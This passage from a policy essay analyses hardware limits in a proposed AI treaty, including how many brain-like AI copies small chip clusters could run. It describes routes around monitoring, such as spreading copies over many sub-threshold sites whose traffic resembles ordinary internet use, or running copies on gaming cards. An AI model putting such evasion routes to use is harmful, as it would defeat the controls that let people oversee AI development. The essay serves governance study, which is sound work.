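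They chose the figure of 16 chips partly to make illegal training slow. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned amount. That delay would seriously hinder someone training a language model. For brain-like AI, though, the same chips could perform the computation of a full upbringing in six and a half weeks if r is 1e14, or 15 months if r is 1e15. The run that Byrnes forecasts would take them 15 days. It would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster.

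Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They expect alternatives to today's methods to need far less computing, and write that the agreement "would not be robust to their success." They say the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but they picked 16 partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. A limit of eight would only halve the number of copies in each hidden cluster.

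### Ten thousand small builders

Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

Suppose 10,000 groups each buy ten H100s. If r is 1e14, each group can run 100 copies, for a total of a million, as many as Aguirre's cap would allow one system. If r is 1e15, the total is 100,000. The groups would need 100,000 H100s in all, about one in 400 of the world's AI chips in late 2026, and none would have a cluster large enough to register under MIRI's treaty. If each group had 16 chips, the most the treaty allows without registration, the total at r = 1e14 would rise to 1.6 million copies.

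The 10,000 groups are only an illustration, because a group that can train an AI won't necessarily do so. A million copies split among 10,000 owners would be less dangerous in some ways than a million with one owner. The owners would have different aims and might compete, and no single group could put a million copies to work on one plan. But the world would have just as many copies, and any group could be careless.

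One builder could also imitate this pattern by spreading copies over many sites. Training works best in a single data centre because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Forethought points out that running a model is much easier to spread out. A brain-like copy may need only a tenth of an H100 if r is 1e14, or one H100 if r is 1e15, and copies can work together by sending each other text over an ordinary internet connection. With no more than 16 H100s at each site, a builder who wanted 1,000 copies could split 100 H100s across seven sites in the first case, or 1,000 across 63 sites in the second.

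MIRI's treaty would forbid this, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would have trouble noticing it, though, because text sent between copies looks like any other internet traffic. Sales records are more promising, because the treaty would require countries to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. One customer buying 1,000 H100s for 63 addresses would stand out, although someone buying only ten chips would not.

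Gaming cards are another gap in these limits. *Compute Governance* says existing proposals consistently assume that advanced AI research requires the newest specialised chips. Byrnes expects that one gaming card can run a copy, in which case he thinks only totalitarian surveillance could control who runs one. MIRI's definition includes hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but a single gaming card is far below its limit.

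### One builder's growth and the first copies

A hardware limit would work best against a single builder who tries to grow quickly. In the earlier example, a builder who rented ten H100s and reinvested the income had 59,000 copies after a year at r = 1e15. Under a 16-chip limit, that builder would reach the limit within two months and need permission to expand further. Without permission, the builder could run at most 16 copies, or 160 at r = 1e14. The growth would be hard to hide because the chips would be in data centres that inspectors already monitored.

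The number of copies can grow even if growth in chips is limited, because r can fall. If the builder finds a way to run each copy with a tenth of the computing, the same chips can run 1,600 copies instead of 160. The copies could help with that research, and 160 of them working around the clock would put in the hours of about 670 full-time employees. MIRI's treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the cluster limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but someone would have to notice the improvement first.

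A limit of this size cannot stop someone from running the first few copies if the AI is as efficient as Byrnes expects, because a single H100 could run them. If a handful of copies could design a pandemic, a cap that only stops their owner from running thousands would not prevent that.

The limit could prevent even the first copy if Greenblatt is right that early versions will use computing inefficiently. If learning and running both take 1,000 times as much computing as a brain needs, each copy needs at least 100 H100s to run at human speed, so 16 chips could run one at no more than 16% of that speed. Training it on those chips would take more than 120 years. Building such a system within a few years would require a cluster large enough that it would have to be registered, and the training run would also exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

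This protection would last only until researchers found a more efficient version, and they could do much of that work in experiments too small for any hardware limit to affect. MIRI's treaty therefore also restricts research. Training runs above 1e22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and countries would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

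Byrnes agrees that the research matters more than the data centres, but he considers restrictions on experiments with toy models so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He cites an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. MIRI's plan would need far more political support than that attempt had, and Scher and colleagues say this support doesn't yet exist.
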